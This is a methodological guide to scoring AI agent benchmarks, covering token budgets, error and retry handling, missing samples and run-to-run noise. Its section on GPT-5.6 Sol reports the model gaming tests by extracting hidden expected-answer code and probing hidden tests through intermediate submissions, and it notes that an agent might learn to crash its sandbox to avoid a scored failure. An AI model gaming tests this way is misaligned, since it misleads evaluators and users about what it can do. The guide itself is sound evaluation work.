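These results don't necessarily conflict with AISI's. METR used different tasks and tested models released in 2025, while AISI found the largest gains for newer models. AISI also acknowledges that METR's results suggest its own findings may not apply to all software tasks. A team therefore has to check its budget on its own benchmark, and again for each new model.

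A very tight limit can make a capable model fail almost every task. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026), a model limited to 115,000 output tokens passed only 1 of 48 attempts at construction tasks, because it used up its tokens before writing anything. With a limit of 230,000 tokens, it passed 32 of 62. The higher limit also cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of at least eight, because the shorter attempts used energy but produced almost nothing.

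### More budget or more attempts

A larger total budget can pay for longer attempts, more attempts or both. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, has 68 open mathematical problems and allows at most $300 or 72 hours for each. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two within these limits. Five problems were solved across all reported attempts, which cost over $220,000 in total.

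At $300 per problem, one pass over the set costs at most $20,400, so the larger effort cost more than ten times as much. It is unclear how much the longer attempts contributed to the figure of five, because repeated tries also raised it. An agent with an independent 3% chance of solving a problem in each attempt has a 26% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, even with no increase in the budget per attempt. The two results therefore do not lie on the same curve S(B).

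McFadyen and colleagues separated the two effects by dividing the same total number of tokens among ten shorter attempts and counting a task as solved if any of them succeeded. This raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Short attempts seem to work well when a task allows quick guesses and badly when the agent needs a long time to make progress. Someone still has to identify the correct answer among the ten, which is easy for a benchmark with a scorer but can be difficult in practice.

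### Three ways to choose a budget

Many evaluators give every model the same budget, which shows how much each model achieves with it and makes changes over time easy to follow. At 10 million tokens, for example, the average number of steps that models completed in a 32-step network attack rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. The UK AI Security Institute capped its time horizons at 2.5 million tokens partly because, without the cap, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a horizon. It acknowledges that the cap understates what models can do.

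The main objection to a single budget is that it favours some models over others, as in the invented example. Equal token counts may not mean equal work, and METR warns against comparing models' absolute token use because their APIs and scaffolds differ. Outsiders also often cannot match the budget behind a published score. McFadyen and colleagues found no token limit in 42 of the 61 published sources they checked. They recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range, so that readers can see where the ranking changes.

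The second policy is to raise the budget until the score stops rising. This shows what a model can do when the budget doesn't constrain it, which matters most for safety tests because a determined attacker may use a far larger budget than a typical benchmark allows. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets" based on this idea, where a budget is large enough when more tokens no longer allow the model to solve harder tasks.

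This can get expensive, and some curves do not level off within any budget tried so far. A curve may also flatten only because something else stops the agent, such as a timeout or poor management of a long conversation. The policy may give each model a different budget, so the result is a poor measure of efficiency. A team that decides model by model when to stop may be more generous to the model it prefers, so it should choose the stopping rule before it sees any scores.

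An equal-cost policy shows a buyer which model achieves most for a given sum. It lets a cheaper model make up for weaker work by using more tokens. In the invented example, if model B's tokens cost four times as much as A's, the money that buys 20 million tokens for A buys only 5 million for B. A then scores 53 and B scores 50. If both get 20 million tokens, B scores 66 and A still scores 53.

This ranking can change with prices and caching. The cost also needs to include paid tools. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares security agents by cost and counts web searches and lookups in outside databases. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks, larger budgets led to more successes. On BOTS v1, a set of investigation tasks for defenders, Claude Opus 4.8 reached the highest score at a lower cost than some other models. Agents on BOTS v1 often spent more money on searches after missing the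 key piece of evidence.

Irregular proposes a related measure:

cost per success = total cost of all attempts / number of successes

The average cost per success is high at very low budgets, because almost no attempt succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the additional spending goes to attempts that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the lowest point of this curve to avoid overspending. That point is a sensible budget for a buyer, but it can be too low for a safety test, because spending just beyond it may still produce successes, though each costs more than the average so far.

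### Cutting a long run after the fact

A team does not have to run the benchmark again for every point on the curve. It can run once with a large budget and calculate the score at any smaller one:

1. For each attempt, find the first correct submission in the log.
2. Add up the tokens, turns or dollars that the agent had used by then.
3. Choose a smaller budget B.
4. Count the attempt as a success if that total is at most B, and as a failure otherwise.
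5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of B.

This takes almost no compute beyond the single long run. It also removes much of the noise from the comparison, because every budget is scored on the same attempts. *Beyond Success Rate* argues that claims about budgets are most credible when they rest on such paired comparisons. The method can only estimate scores for limits smaller than the one used in the run, since an attempt that stopped at 2 million tokens doesn't show what would have happened at 5 million.

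The calculation assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have done the same things until the budget ran out. This is reasonable if nothing in the prompt, the scaffold or the tools depends on the budget, but it fails if the agent knows how much it has left. METR's agents receive this information, and METR notes that an agent with too few tokens may "panic" and submit many of its solutions at the end. In METR's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, some models' curves rose just before the limit because the agents received a reminder to submit.

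Suppose an agent has a budget of 8 million tokens and gets a reminder at 7.8 million that the budget is nearly used up. If a team estimates the score at 4 million by cutting the log there, it counts every attempt still unfinished at that point as a failure. An agent with a real limit of 4 million would have received its reminder at about 3.8 million and submitted whatever it had, and some of those answers would have been correct. The cut log therefore probably understates the score at 4 million. An agent that knows its budget is small may also plan differently from the first turn, for instance by skipping tests, and cutting the log can't reproduce that change.

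It is still unclear how strongly agents respond to a stated budget. In one check, *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* told the agent that it had 115,000 tokens but allowed it 230,000. The agent passed all four attempts, compared with one of eight when the real limit was also 115,000, so the paper concludes that only the enforced budget mattered. Four attempts on two tasks are little evidence for that conclusion. In the same study, an agent that received a notice about its budget used the notice to stop in time, so a running count may affect behaviour more than a number in the instructions.

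Scoring can cause a smaller error. Suppose an agent finishes a correct repair at 3.9 million tokens but submits it at 4.1 million. If the scorer tests the files in the sandbox, it would mark the repair as correct after a real limit of 4 million stopped the agent, but the cut run counts it as a failure.

A team can check for these problems by running part of the benchmark with the smaller limit and comparing the result with the cut curve. If the two agree within noise, cutting is probably good enough for that setup. Hiding the budget from the agent makes cutting more reliable, but more attempts may then end without a submission.

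### Checking whether a limit is binding

A limit is binding if a larger one would change the score. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, written for the Inspect Evals benchmark collection, recommends having a capable model attempt the task before choosing a limit, to see how many turns, tokens or seconds it needs. The trial shows that the task is possible within the limit, but another model may need more. For example, some models write a plan in one turn and make the tool call in the next.

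The simplest check after a run is the share of attempts that reached the limit without a correct answer. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs with feedback, agents on SWE-Bench Pro succeeded in 68.7% of attempts and ran out of tokens in 0.3%, so a larger token budget could have raised the score to 69.0% at most. On Terminal-Bench, agents succeeded in 65.8% and ran out in 13.2%, so the upper bound was 79.0%. Nearly all the other attempts ended because the harness stops agents that keep submitting the same answer. This rule is also a limit, and the bounds apply only if it stays in place.

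Without feedback, agents used up their tokens in 34.5% of Terminal-Bench attempts. Some had already submitted a correct answer but kept working because nobody told them it was correct. The share of attempts that ran out of tokens needs to exclude these.

A low share can also be misleading. Agents that know their budget may hurry to submit just before the limit, so almost none reach it even though many needed more time. Counting the attempts that used more than, say, 90% of the budget can reveal this. The UK AI Security Institute notes that Inspect's log records each sample's number of turns and, if there was a token limit, how much of it the sample used. The team should compare usage with every limit that was in force, because an agent that never came near its token limit may have run out of time.

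The slope of the curve at the limit gives another check. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the scores, in percentage points, at the full budget and at half of it:

slope = (S(B) − S(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is the number of points the score would gain from a tenfold increase in the budget if the curve kept its current slope. The paper treats anything below 1 point as a plateau. This test is strict because it allows a rise of only 0.3 points between half the budget and the full budget. With 860 attempts per model on Terminal-Bench, three successes in the second half of the budget are enough to exceed that limit. All six models exceeded it at 10 million tokens, so their curves were still rising, but they would not necessarily have gained much from a larger budget.

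If many attempts reach the limit or the slope is clearly positive, the most direct test is to repeat the run with a larger budget, as METR did with 32 million tokens. To save money, a team can repeat only the attempts that the limit stopped, as long as the agents did not know their budget. Repeating every failure and keeping the better result would also give a second chance to agents that submitted a wrong answer, which would raise the score even if the limit had no effect.

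## Errors, retries and missing samples

An attempt that runs out of tokens or time still gets a score, nearly always zero. Other attempts end without a score, for example because the provider's API failed or the grading model sent an unreadable reply. The team has to count these attempts as failures, leave them out or run them again, and this choice can change the overall benchmark score.

### Which outcomes count

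UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* sets out which outcomes Inspect includes in the denominator when it calculates accuracy. The table gives the rules as of November 2026 for a run that continues after errors.

| Outcome | What Inspect records | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, or an answer in the wrong format | incorrect | yes |
| Empty reply or refusal | usually "no answer" or incorrect, both worth 0 | yes |
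| Limit reached | a score for the work so far | yes |
| Infrastructure error, or a bug in the scaffold or scorer | an error and no score | no |
| Grader gave no readable verdict | "unscored", with a reason | no |
| Sample outside the scorer's scope | no score entry | no |
| Sample never started | nothing | no |

Inspect handles an unreadable reply differently depending on which model wrote it. If the tested model doesn't follow the required format, Inspect marks the answer incorrect, because following the format is part of the task. If a grader model's reply is unreadable, Inspect leaves the sample unscored, because the grader is part of the measurement. Inspect's built-in scorers don't retry the grading request in that case.

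UK AISI gives an example with four samples: one correct answer, one wrong answer, one scoring error and one unreadable verdict. Inspect reports 50% because it counts only the first two. If all four had been scored, the result could have been from 25% to 75%.

A scorer can also skip a sample. UK AISI's *Custom Scorers* gives the example of a scorer for code tests that skips the essay questions in a mixed dataset. Inspect does not include skipped samples in its count of unscored samples, so if a scorer skipped some by mistake, the benchmark results would cover fewer samples and that count would not show it.

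### The range that missing results allow

Suppose a run of 200 samples ends with 120 correct answers, 70 wrong answers and 10 errors. If the team drops the errors, the score is 120/190, or 63.2%. If it counts them as failures, the score is 120/200, or 60.0%. If all ten attempts would have succeeded, the score without errors would have been 130/200, or 65.0%. With N samples, C correct answers and M missing results:

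C/N ≤ score with nothing missing ≤ (C + M)/N

The range is 5 points wide, equal to the share of missing results. A competing model that scored 62% on all 200 samples could be better or worse than this one. The range accounts only for the missing results, and chance differences between runs add further uncertainty.

Dropping the errors amounts to assuming that the missing samples would have succeeded as often as the others. The resulting error is:

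score after dropping − full score = (M/N) × (success rate on the other samples − success rate on the missing ones)

If all ten missing attempts would have failed, the score of 63.2% is 3.2 points too high. The score is more likely to be too high than too low when errors occur mainly on hard tasks.

A software update can change how missing results are counted without the people running the benchmark choosing to change it. According to UK AISI, Inspect's built-in graders counted unreadable verdicts as incorrect until version 0.3.245 (8 July 2026) made them unscored. If the ten missing results in the example were unreadable verdicts, the update would raise the score from 60.0% to 63.2%.

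Missing results are harder to notice when a run has several epochs. By default, Inspect averages each sample's scored attempts before it counts the unscored samples. A sample with one correct attempt and one unscored attempt therefore gets full marks and isn't counted as unscored. The scores of the individual attempts still show the gap, so a team should count missing results there.

### The 477 problems in OpenAI's runs

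Some samples are missing because evaluators chose not to run them. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives SWE-bench Verified scores for a fixed subset of 477 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI had validated on its own infrastructure. The best result was 71%, from a version of o3 without the usual refusals. Its score on all 500 problems would have been between 67.7% and 72.3%, depending on how many of the other 23 it solved.

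OpenAI used the same subset in all the runs it reported there, so the missing problems don't make comparisons among those models unfair. Comparisons with other companies' models are less certain. Epoch AI notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score covered 489 problems, while later Anthropic releases used all 500.

Epoch AI leaves out 16 problems that do not run reliably on its infrastructure, for instance because their tests need network access. In the worst case, a model that solved all the other problems and none of these would score 3.2 points too high. Epoch AI used other published results to show that the real effect is probably much smaller. At least one run on the public leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16, and removing all 16 would have changed GPT-5 mini's score there from 59.9% to 59.8%. Any team can do the same check if another evaluator has published results for each problem.

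Excluding a problem because its tests do not run is also less risky than excluding it because an agent crashed on it, since the agent's behaviour does not affect the first decision. In OpenAI's older method for SWE-bench, the model's behaviour did affect the denominator. Models released before o3-mini had five tries at each problem, and OpenAI averaged only over the tries that produced a patch (a proposed code change). A model that produced one correct patch and four empty ones scored 100% on that problem, but would have scored 20% if the empty patches had counted as failures. If all five tries were empty, the problem counted as failed. For o3-mini and later models, OpenAI averaged over four tries with a different scaffold and found that errors no longer affected the results much.

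Faulty tests can do more damage than missing problems, because they mark correct solutions wrong and nothing appears to be missing. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected working solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, compared with the 4.6% missing from the o3 runs.

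### Refusals

When a model refuses in its own words, the harness treats the refusal like any other reply. A safety classifier, a separate system that screens requests, can also block the model from answering. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says its API returns this kind of refusal as a normal response, not an error. By default, Inspect's standard agent then stops, and the harness scores the attempt. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that the score is typically zero and "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task".

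Inspect has two other ways to handle refusals. The `fail_on_refusal` setting turns them into errors, which drop out of the denominator if the run tolerates errors. For some Claude models, Inspect can instead have Anthropic's API pass a refused request to another Claude model. The attempt then continues with answers from a model the team did not set out to test, although the log records which model answered.

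Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 security tasks and solves 60 of the other 80. It scores 60% if refusals count as failures and 75% if the team drops them. If a fallback model solves 8 of the refused tasks, the score is 68%. Customers get the 60% result without the fallback and the 68% result with it. The 75% is a poor estimate of the model's underlying ability, because classifiers are likely to block the most dangerous tasks, which may also be the hardest. Testing a version without the classifiers is a better way to measure that ability.

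The scaffold can also affect the number of refusals. As of November 2026, Inspect's standard agent does not retry a refused request, while its Deep Agent scaffold retries up to three times. If each try had an independent 30% chance of refusal, all four would fail only 0.8% of the time. But a classifier may well block the same request every time.

### Settings for errors

By default, Inspect stops the whole run at the first sample error (November 2026). UK AISI's *Handling Errors* describes three settings that change this:

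- `fail_on_error` sets how many errors the run tolerates. A value of 0.1 allows errors in up to 10% of the samples, 5 allows five errors, and "false" allows any number.
- `retry_on_error` runs a sample again after an error, once or as many times as the team specifies.
- `score_on_error` scores the unfinished work if the sample still has an error after its last retry.

In the 200-sample example, the default produces no final score. With an error tolerance of 10%, the run finishes and reports 63.2%. Turning on `score_on_error` gives 60.0% if all ten unfinished attempts are scored as failures. The score could be higher if the scorer tests files that an agent had already repaired.

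The scorer must handle unfinished work, such as a conversation without a final answer. If the scorer crashes too, the sample ends with an error and no score, so the sample drops out of the denominator again. Up to version 0.3.247 (16 July 2026), Inspect could show a score for an errored sample in the log but leave that score out of the average.

The harness process can also die, for instance when the machine loses power. Inspect keeps recent samples in a separate database for three days and can recover the completed ones from it. By default, a retry then reruns the samples that were in progress. These are more likely to be long attempts, because a long attempt is more likely to be under way when the process dies.

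If the same few samples hang on every retry, the team can record them as errors and close the log with the status "success". A log with that status may therefore contain samples without scores. Since version 0.3.221 (May 2026), Inspect has calculated scores for cancelled runs too. These scores cover only the samples that finished before the cancellation, so they will be too high if agents finish easy tasks sooner than hard ones.

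### How retries can raise a score

Retrying an errored sample can prevent a missing result, but it also gives the model another attempt. This unfairly raises the model's score if errors are more common in attempts that would have failed anyway.

Suppose half of all attempts would succeed, and 40% of the failing ones crash before they finish. Out of 100 attempts, 50 succeed, 30 give a wrong answer and 20 crash. If the harness retries the 20 crashed attempts once, 10 of them succeed, and the score rises from 50% to 60%. With a success rate of s, a crash rate of c and up to r retries:

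score = s × (1 − cʳ⁺¹) / (1 − c)

Suppose each attempt has a probability s = 0.5 of succeeding and a probability c = 0.2 of failing in a way that triggers a retry. Allowing up to two retries raises the expected score from 50% to 62%, and unlimited retries raise it to s/(1 − c), or 62.5%. The score rises because the harness replaces some of the model's failures with new attempts, not because the model has improved.

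Dropping the crashed attempts would also give 62.5% in this example, because every sample is equally difficult. When difficulty varies, dropping can inflate the score more than retrying. Suppose half of the samples are easy, with 80% success and no crashes, and the other half are hard, with 20% success, 20% wrong answers and 60% crashes. If the crashed attempts would have failed anyway, the correct score is 50%. Unlimited retries give 65%, and dropping the crashes gives 71%, because it also removes many of the hard samples from the average.

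### When retries are harmless

Retries do not bias a score if, for each sample, an attempt that would succeed is as likely to hit an error as one that would fail. Suppose an outage stops 20% of all attempts at random, and half of attempts would otherwise succeed. The first pass gives 40% correct, 40% wrong and 20% errors. With unlimited retries, the score is 0.4/0.8, or the correct 50%. Counting the errors as failures would give 40%.

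Even random network faults may not meet this condition, because longer attempts make more requests. If each request has a 0.5% chance of an error that ends the attempt, a 20-turn attempt has a 9.5% chance of hitting one, and a 200-turn attempt has a 63% chance. In an extreme case where every successful attempt takes 20 turns and every failing one takes 200, unlimited retries would turn a true score of 50% into a measured score of 71%.

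Repeating only the failed request avoids most of this problem. The agent keeps its conversation and files, so it does not get a new attempt, though it may lose time. Inspect also has checkpoints, which save the state of a long attempt at intervals. Since version 0.3.287 (31 October 2026), a retry after an error has resumed from the latest checkpoint if there is one. This should reduce the bias, because the agent keeps most of its earlier mistakes along with its progress.

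If a grader's API fails and the team has turned on `retry_on_error`, Inspect may rerun the whole sample, which gives the tested model a second attempt even though only the grader failed. Inspect also has a separate command that scores the stored answer again, which supplies the missing score without changing the answer.

UK AISI warns that retries can bias results. For example, if only certain inputs trigger a bug in an agent, retrying gives those inputs more chances than the others. UK AISI advises checking after the run that the results for retried samples do not differ significantly from those for the rest.

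This check can find groups of samples that behave differently, but it misses the bias in the first example above. With unlimited retries, 62.5% of the retried samples eventually succeed, the same rate as for samples that never crashed (50 out of 80), even though the retries have raised the score by 12.5 points.

It therefore also makes sense to calculate the range from the first attempts alone. In the same example, this range is 50% to 70%, which includes the correct score and shows how much the result depends on the retries. Inspect keeps the original errors of each retried sample, and reading them can narrow the range by showing which errors the agent caused. Different error rates between models on the same infrastructure are another warning, because random faults should affect all models about equally unless some make many more requests.

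### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

A team may also have to decide how to treat attempts that finished normally, such as those in which the model cheated. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its standard agent. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

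METR calculated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

These are the same three treatments as in the 200-sample example, but the results differ by a factor of more than 20. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several especially informative long tasks, so the middle figure is extremely uncertain. The highest figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

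The choice affects how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Either of the other figures would suggest a very large advance. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. It concluded from the long-term trend and other benchmark results from OpenAI that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors.

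If the question is what the model will deliver, a failure is the right result for an attempt in which it cheats, because it has not done the task. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting a failure can understate its ability. Discarding the attempt avoids assuming either success or failure, but it removes the tasks on which the model tends to cheat. METR believes that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can influence how much a model cheats, so another team may find a different amount.

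How cheating was scored mattered much less when cheating was rare. In METR's earlier test of o3, about 1% of attempts involved cheating, according to OpenAI's summary, and METR also scored successful cheating attempts as zero.

### Crashes as performance or as missing data

One view is that a crash is part of an agent's performance. A customer whose coding agent crashes does not get a working program, whatever the cause. UK AISI notes that some benchmarks are designed to treat an error during the attempt as a meaningful result. Dropping crashes also creates a bad incentive, because a stuck agent that shuts down its own sandbox gets a higher score than if it had submitted a wrong answer. METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a model might learn to do this.

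The opposite view is that a crash is missing data, because a provider's outage is unrelated to whether the model could have solved the task. Counting the crash as a failure makes the score depend on the day of the run, so another team could not reproduce the score.

A workable rule is to count an error as a failure if it was caused by the thing being measured, and to rerun the sample otherwise. Epoch AI's practice fits this rule. When it compared API providers, it counted API errors as failures because the providers' reliability was part of the comparison. For the model scores on its benchmarking hub, it clears all errors before publishing a result, except in "pathological cases".

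Whether an error counts as a failure or calls for a rerun depends on its cause and on what is being tested. If a bug in the scaffold crashes an attempt, the attempt counts as a failure in a test of a finished product such as Claude Code. In a test of the model alone, the team should fix the bug and rerun all the samples, since the fix may also affect attempts that did not crash. If an agent runs out of memory because it installed large packages, the attempt has failed under the benchmark's stated limit, but if the container had less memory than the benchmark specifies, the sample needs a rerun.

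A retry helps only if the fault is temporary. A multiple-choice question with no answer choices will cause an error every time, so the team should repair it or remove it for every model.

When the cause of an error is unknown, the cautious choice for a developer that wants to claim a high score is to count it as a failure. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the cautious choice is to count the error as a success and look at the upper end of the range of possible scores.

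Teams should settle the rules for errors and missing samples before the run. Suppose a competitor's model scored 62% and a team's own model scores 60.0% with errors counted as failures. The team can take the lead by treating errors as missing data instead, and it may sincerely find the case for doing so more convincing after seeing the scores. Small decisions during a run can have the same effect. When an operator cancels a slow sample in Inspect, they can choose to score it or record an error, and that choice determines whether the sample is included in the denominator.

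A rule made in advance also limits how many samples can go missing. With a tolerance of 10%, a completed run may have a range of possible scores 10 points wide, which is too wide to separate two models 3 points apart. On 200 samples, a tolerance of five errors keeps the range to 2.5 points.

Nobody can foresee every error, so a team may have to change its rule after seeing the results. METR had a standard rule for cheating, but it gave a result that METR did not trust. METR published two other figures next to that result, and readers could tell which of the three came from the usual method. A team that changes its rule can likewise publish the results under both the old and new rules, label them, and apply the new rule to every model in the comparison.

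## Repeated runs and the size of chance differences

Even when every attempt finishes and nobody changes the setup, a second run of an agent benchmark usually gives a slightly different score. A team needs to know how large these chance differences are before it can tell whether a 2-point lead reflects a real difference.

### Run noise and selection noise

Suppose a model has a chance pᵢ of solving sample i. If pᵢ = 0.6, the model may solve the sample in one run and fail it in the next. The resulting variation in the score is run noise. Selection noise comes from the choice of samples. If a benchmark uses 500 samples picked from many similar ones, a different 500 would have been slightly easier or harder for the model.

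With n samples and K attempts at each, the variance of the average score is:

on these samples: w / (nK)

on tasks of this kind in general: (b + w/K) / n

Here w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and b is the variance of pᵢ across samples. More attempts per sample shrink w/K but leave b unchanged, so only more samples can reduce selection noise.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applied this standard statistical split to language models, and later studies build on its advice. NIST's *New Report* uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on the given questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on the wider set of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

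When two models face the same samples and the question is which does better on this benchmark, only run noise matters:

variance of the difference = (w_A + w_B) / (nK)

If the question is which model does better on such tasks in general, some selection noise returns:

variance of the difference = (d + w_A/K + w_B/K) / n

where d is the variance between samples of the gap p_A − p_B. A sample that is equally hard for both models does not favour either of them, so d is usually much smaller than the two models' separate b values added together. To benefit from this, a team has to compare the models sample by sample. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap ignores the pairing and can miss a real difference.

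### An example with 500 samples

On a benchmark with 500 samples and w = 0.1 for both models, the standard deviation of a single run is √(0.1/500), or 1.4 points. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or 2.0 points. Even if the models are equally good, one will lead by 2 points or more in about a third of single-run comparisons.

To detect a true gap of Δ, a team needs roughly this many runs of each model:

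runs per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of a single run. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. For a 2-point gap, the result is about 8 runs, or 4,000 attempts per model. A 4-point gap needs only 2 runs, but a 1-point gap needs 32.

These numbers apply to the 500 samples alone. If the model scores 60%, b is 0.14, because b + w equals 0.6 × 0.4 when each attempt scores 0 or 1. The standard deviations are then:

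| Runs | On these samples | On such tasks in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.7 |

Beyond a few runs, repetition hardly improves the estimate for tasks in general.

A team can estimate w from two runs as half the share of samples on which the runs disagree, so 100 disagreements in 500 samples give w = 0.1. With K runs, the estimate for each sample is K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the sample's observed success rate, and w is the average over samples. Calculating the standard deviation of the run scores directly is common but much less precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) simulated five runs of 100 questions and found that the direct estimate had about 500 times the variance of the per-sample estimate.

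### Counting repeated attempts as new samples

Eight runs of 500 samples give 4,000 results, but these are not independent because each sample is repeated eight times. In the example, treating them as independent gives a standard error of √(0.24/4,000), or 0.8 points, which is too large for the benchmark itself (0.5) and far too small for tasks in general (1.7).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this mistake by running each of 16 models five times on 99 recent LeetCode problems. The pooled intervals were typically about half the correct width for new problems and twice the correct width for the fixed set. With correct intervals for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

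*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model gives the same answers every time. Further runs then add no information, but a test that counts them as new data can produce an arbitrarily small p-value.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software, avoids this by default by averaging each sample's attempts before it calculates the standard error. The resulting standard error includes both kinds of noise, so it reflects uncertainty about performance on tasks in general and overstates how much a rerun of the same tasks would differ. If a team turns the averaging off, the standard error may treat every attempt as a separate sample.

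Related samples cause a similar problem. A multilingual benchmark may contain the same question in many languages, and a reading test may have several questions about one text. Miller treated each group as a cluster and found that, on one reading benchmark, the correct standard error was about three times the usual one. Inspect can calculate clustered standard errors if the team specifies the groups.

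### More runs or more samples

With a fixed number of attempts, more samples usually help more than more runs. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give an example in which b is five times w. Four attempts at each of 100 tasks then have a 68% lower standard error than 40 attempts at each of 10 tasks. But new samples may cost far more than attempts, since someone has to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues give the number of attempts per sample that makes best use of a budget:

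best K = √(w × cost of a new sample / (b × cost of an attempt))

In the 500-sample example, if a new sample costs as much as 20 attempts, the best K is about 4.

Small benchmarks need more runs. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Artificial Analysis, which publishes model rankings, ran the 30 problems of AIME25 ten times in autumn 2025 but ran the 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro once. If w were 0.1 on both, AIME25 would still have run noise of 1.8 points after ten runs, compared with 0.3 points for a single run of MMLU-Pro.

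Estimates of how much repetition helps differ. Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most. About 80% of their problems had the same result in all five runs. Wang found much larger benefits when comparing models. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing them problem by problem reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated attempts reduced it to between 2 and 4.

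The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues' 14% is for a single model's score, where differences in difficulty between problems dominate. These differences largely cancel when two models are compared on the same problems, and run noise makes up most of the remaining variation. Temperature also affects which source of noise is larger. Wang found that run noise tends to dominate at temperatures between 0.7 and 1, but selection noise was larger at 0.2 on the code benchmark Wang examined. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3 for most models.

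Many published comparisons rest on one run of each model. For these, Wang suggests a rule of thumb that the standard error of the difference is roughly √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the score and n is the number of samples. For scores near 60% on 500 samples, this is 2.2 points, so a lead of less than about 4.3 points is not significant for tasks in general.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of samples needed:

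n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d + w_A/K_A + w_B/K_B) / Δ²

Miller uses an example with a 3-point gap to advise that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions. But the example contains an arithmetic slip. With the stated correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, d is 1/12 rather than 1/9, and the answer is about 730 questions. Miller also assumes no run noise, so an agent benchmark would need more questions.

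### Sixty thousand attempts at SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, directly measured how much scores vary between runs. They tested three open models with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym. They ran each pairing at the temperature its developers recommend and at 0. They ran each of these twelve configurations ten times on the 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table shows average scores and standard deviations between runs.

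| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. A team should expect a smaller difference between two runs, because ten draws from a normal distribution typically span about three standard deviations. The median standard deviation of 1.5 points is close to the 1.4 in the worked example, so the advice is similar. A team needs 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement.

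Temperature 0 still leaves rounding differences. It did not reduce the noise in any pairing, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with nano-agent and 15 with R2E-Gym. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise even if it works. On true-or-false questions, a model that is right 60% of the time at temperature 1 may always be right at 0, while one that is right 40% of the time may always be wrong. This removes the run noise but makes the samples differ more from each other, and repeating the runs cannot average out that difference.

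Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of attempts at the same problem to find the first token that differed. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and token 56 at temperature 0. The attempts typically diverged within the first 1% of the text.

In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to a class in the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. In one attempt, the model then planned to search for the class, looked in a single file, and broke that file by putting the new method in the wrong place. In the other, it planned to check the source code, searched a whole directory, and solved the problem.

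But early divergence often does not change the result. Devstral-2 with nano-agent solved 49.1% of problems in all five attempts and 23.8% in none, so the outcome was the same every time for about 73% of problems. Bjarnason and colleagues expect results on longer tasks to be noisier because small differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they did not test tasks of different lengths.

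### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) expresses how much of the variation in results comes from differences between samples:

ICC = b / (b + w)

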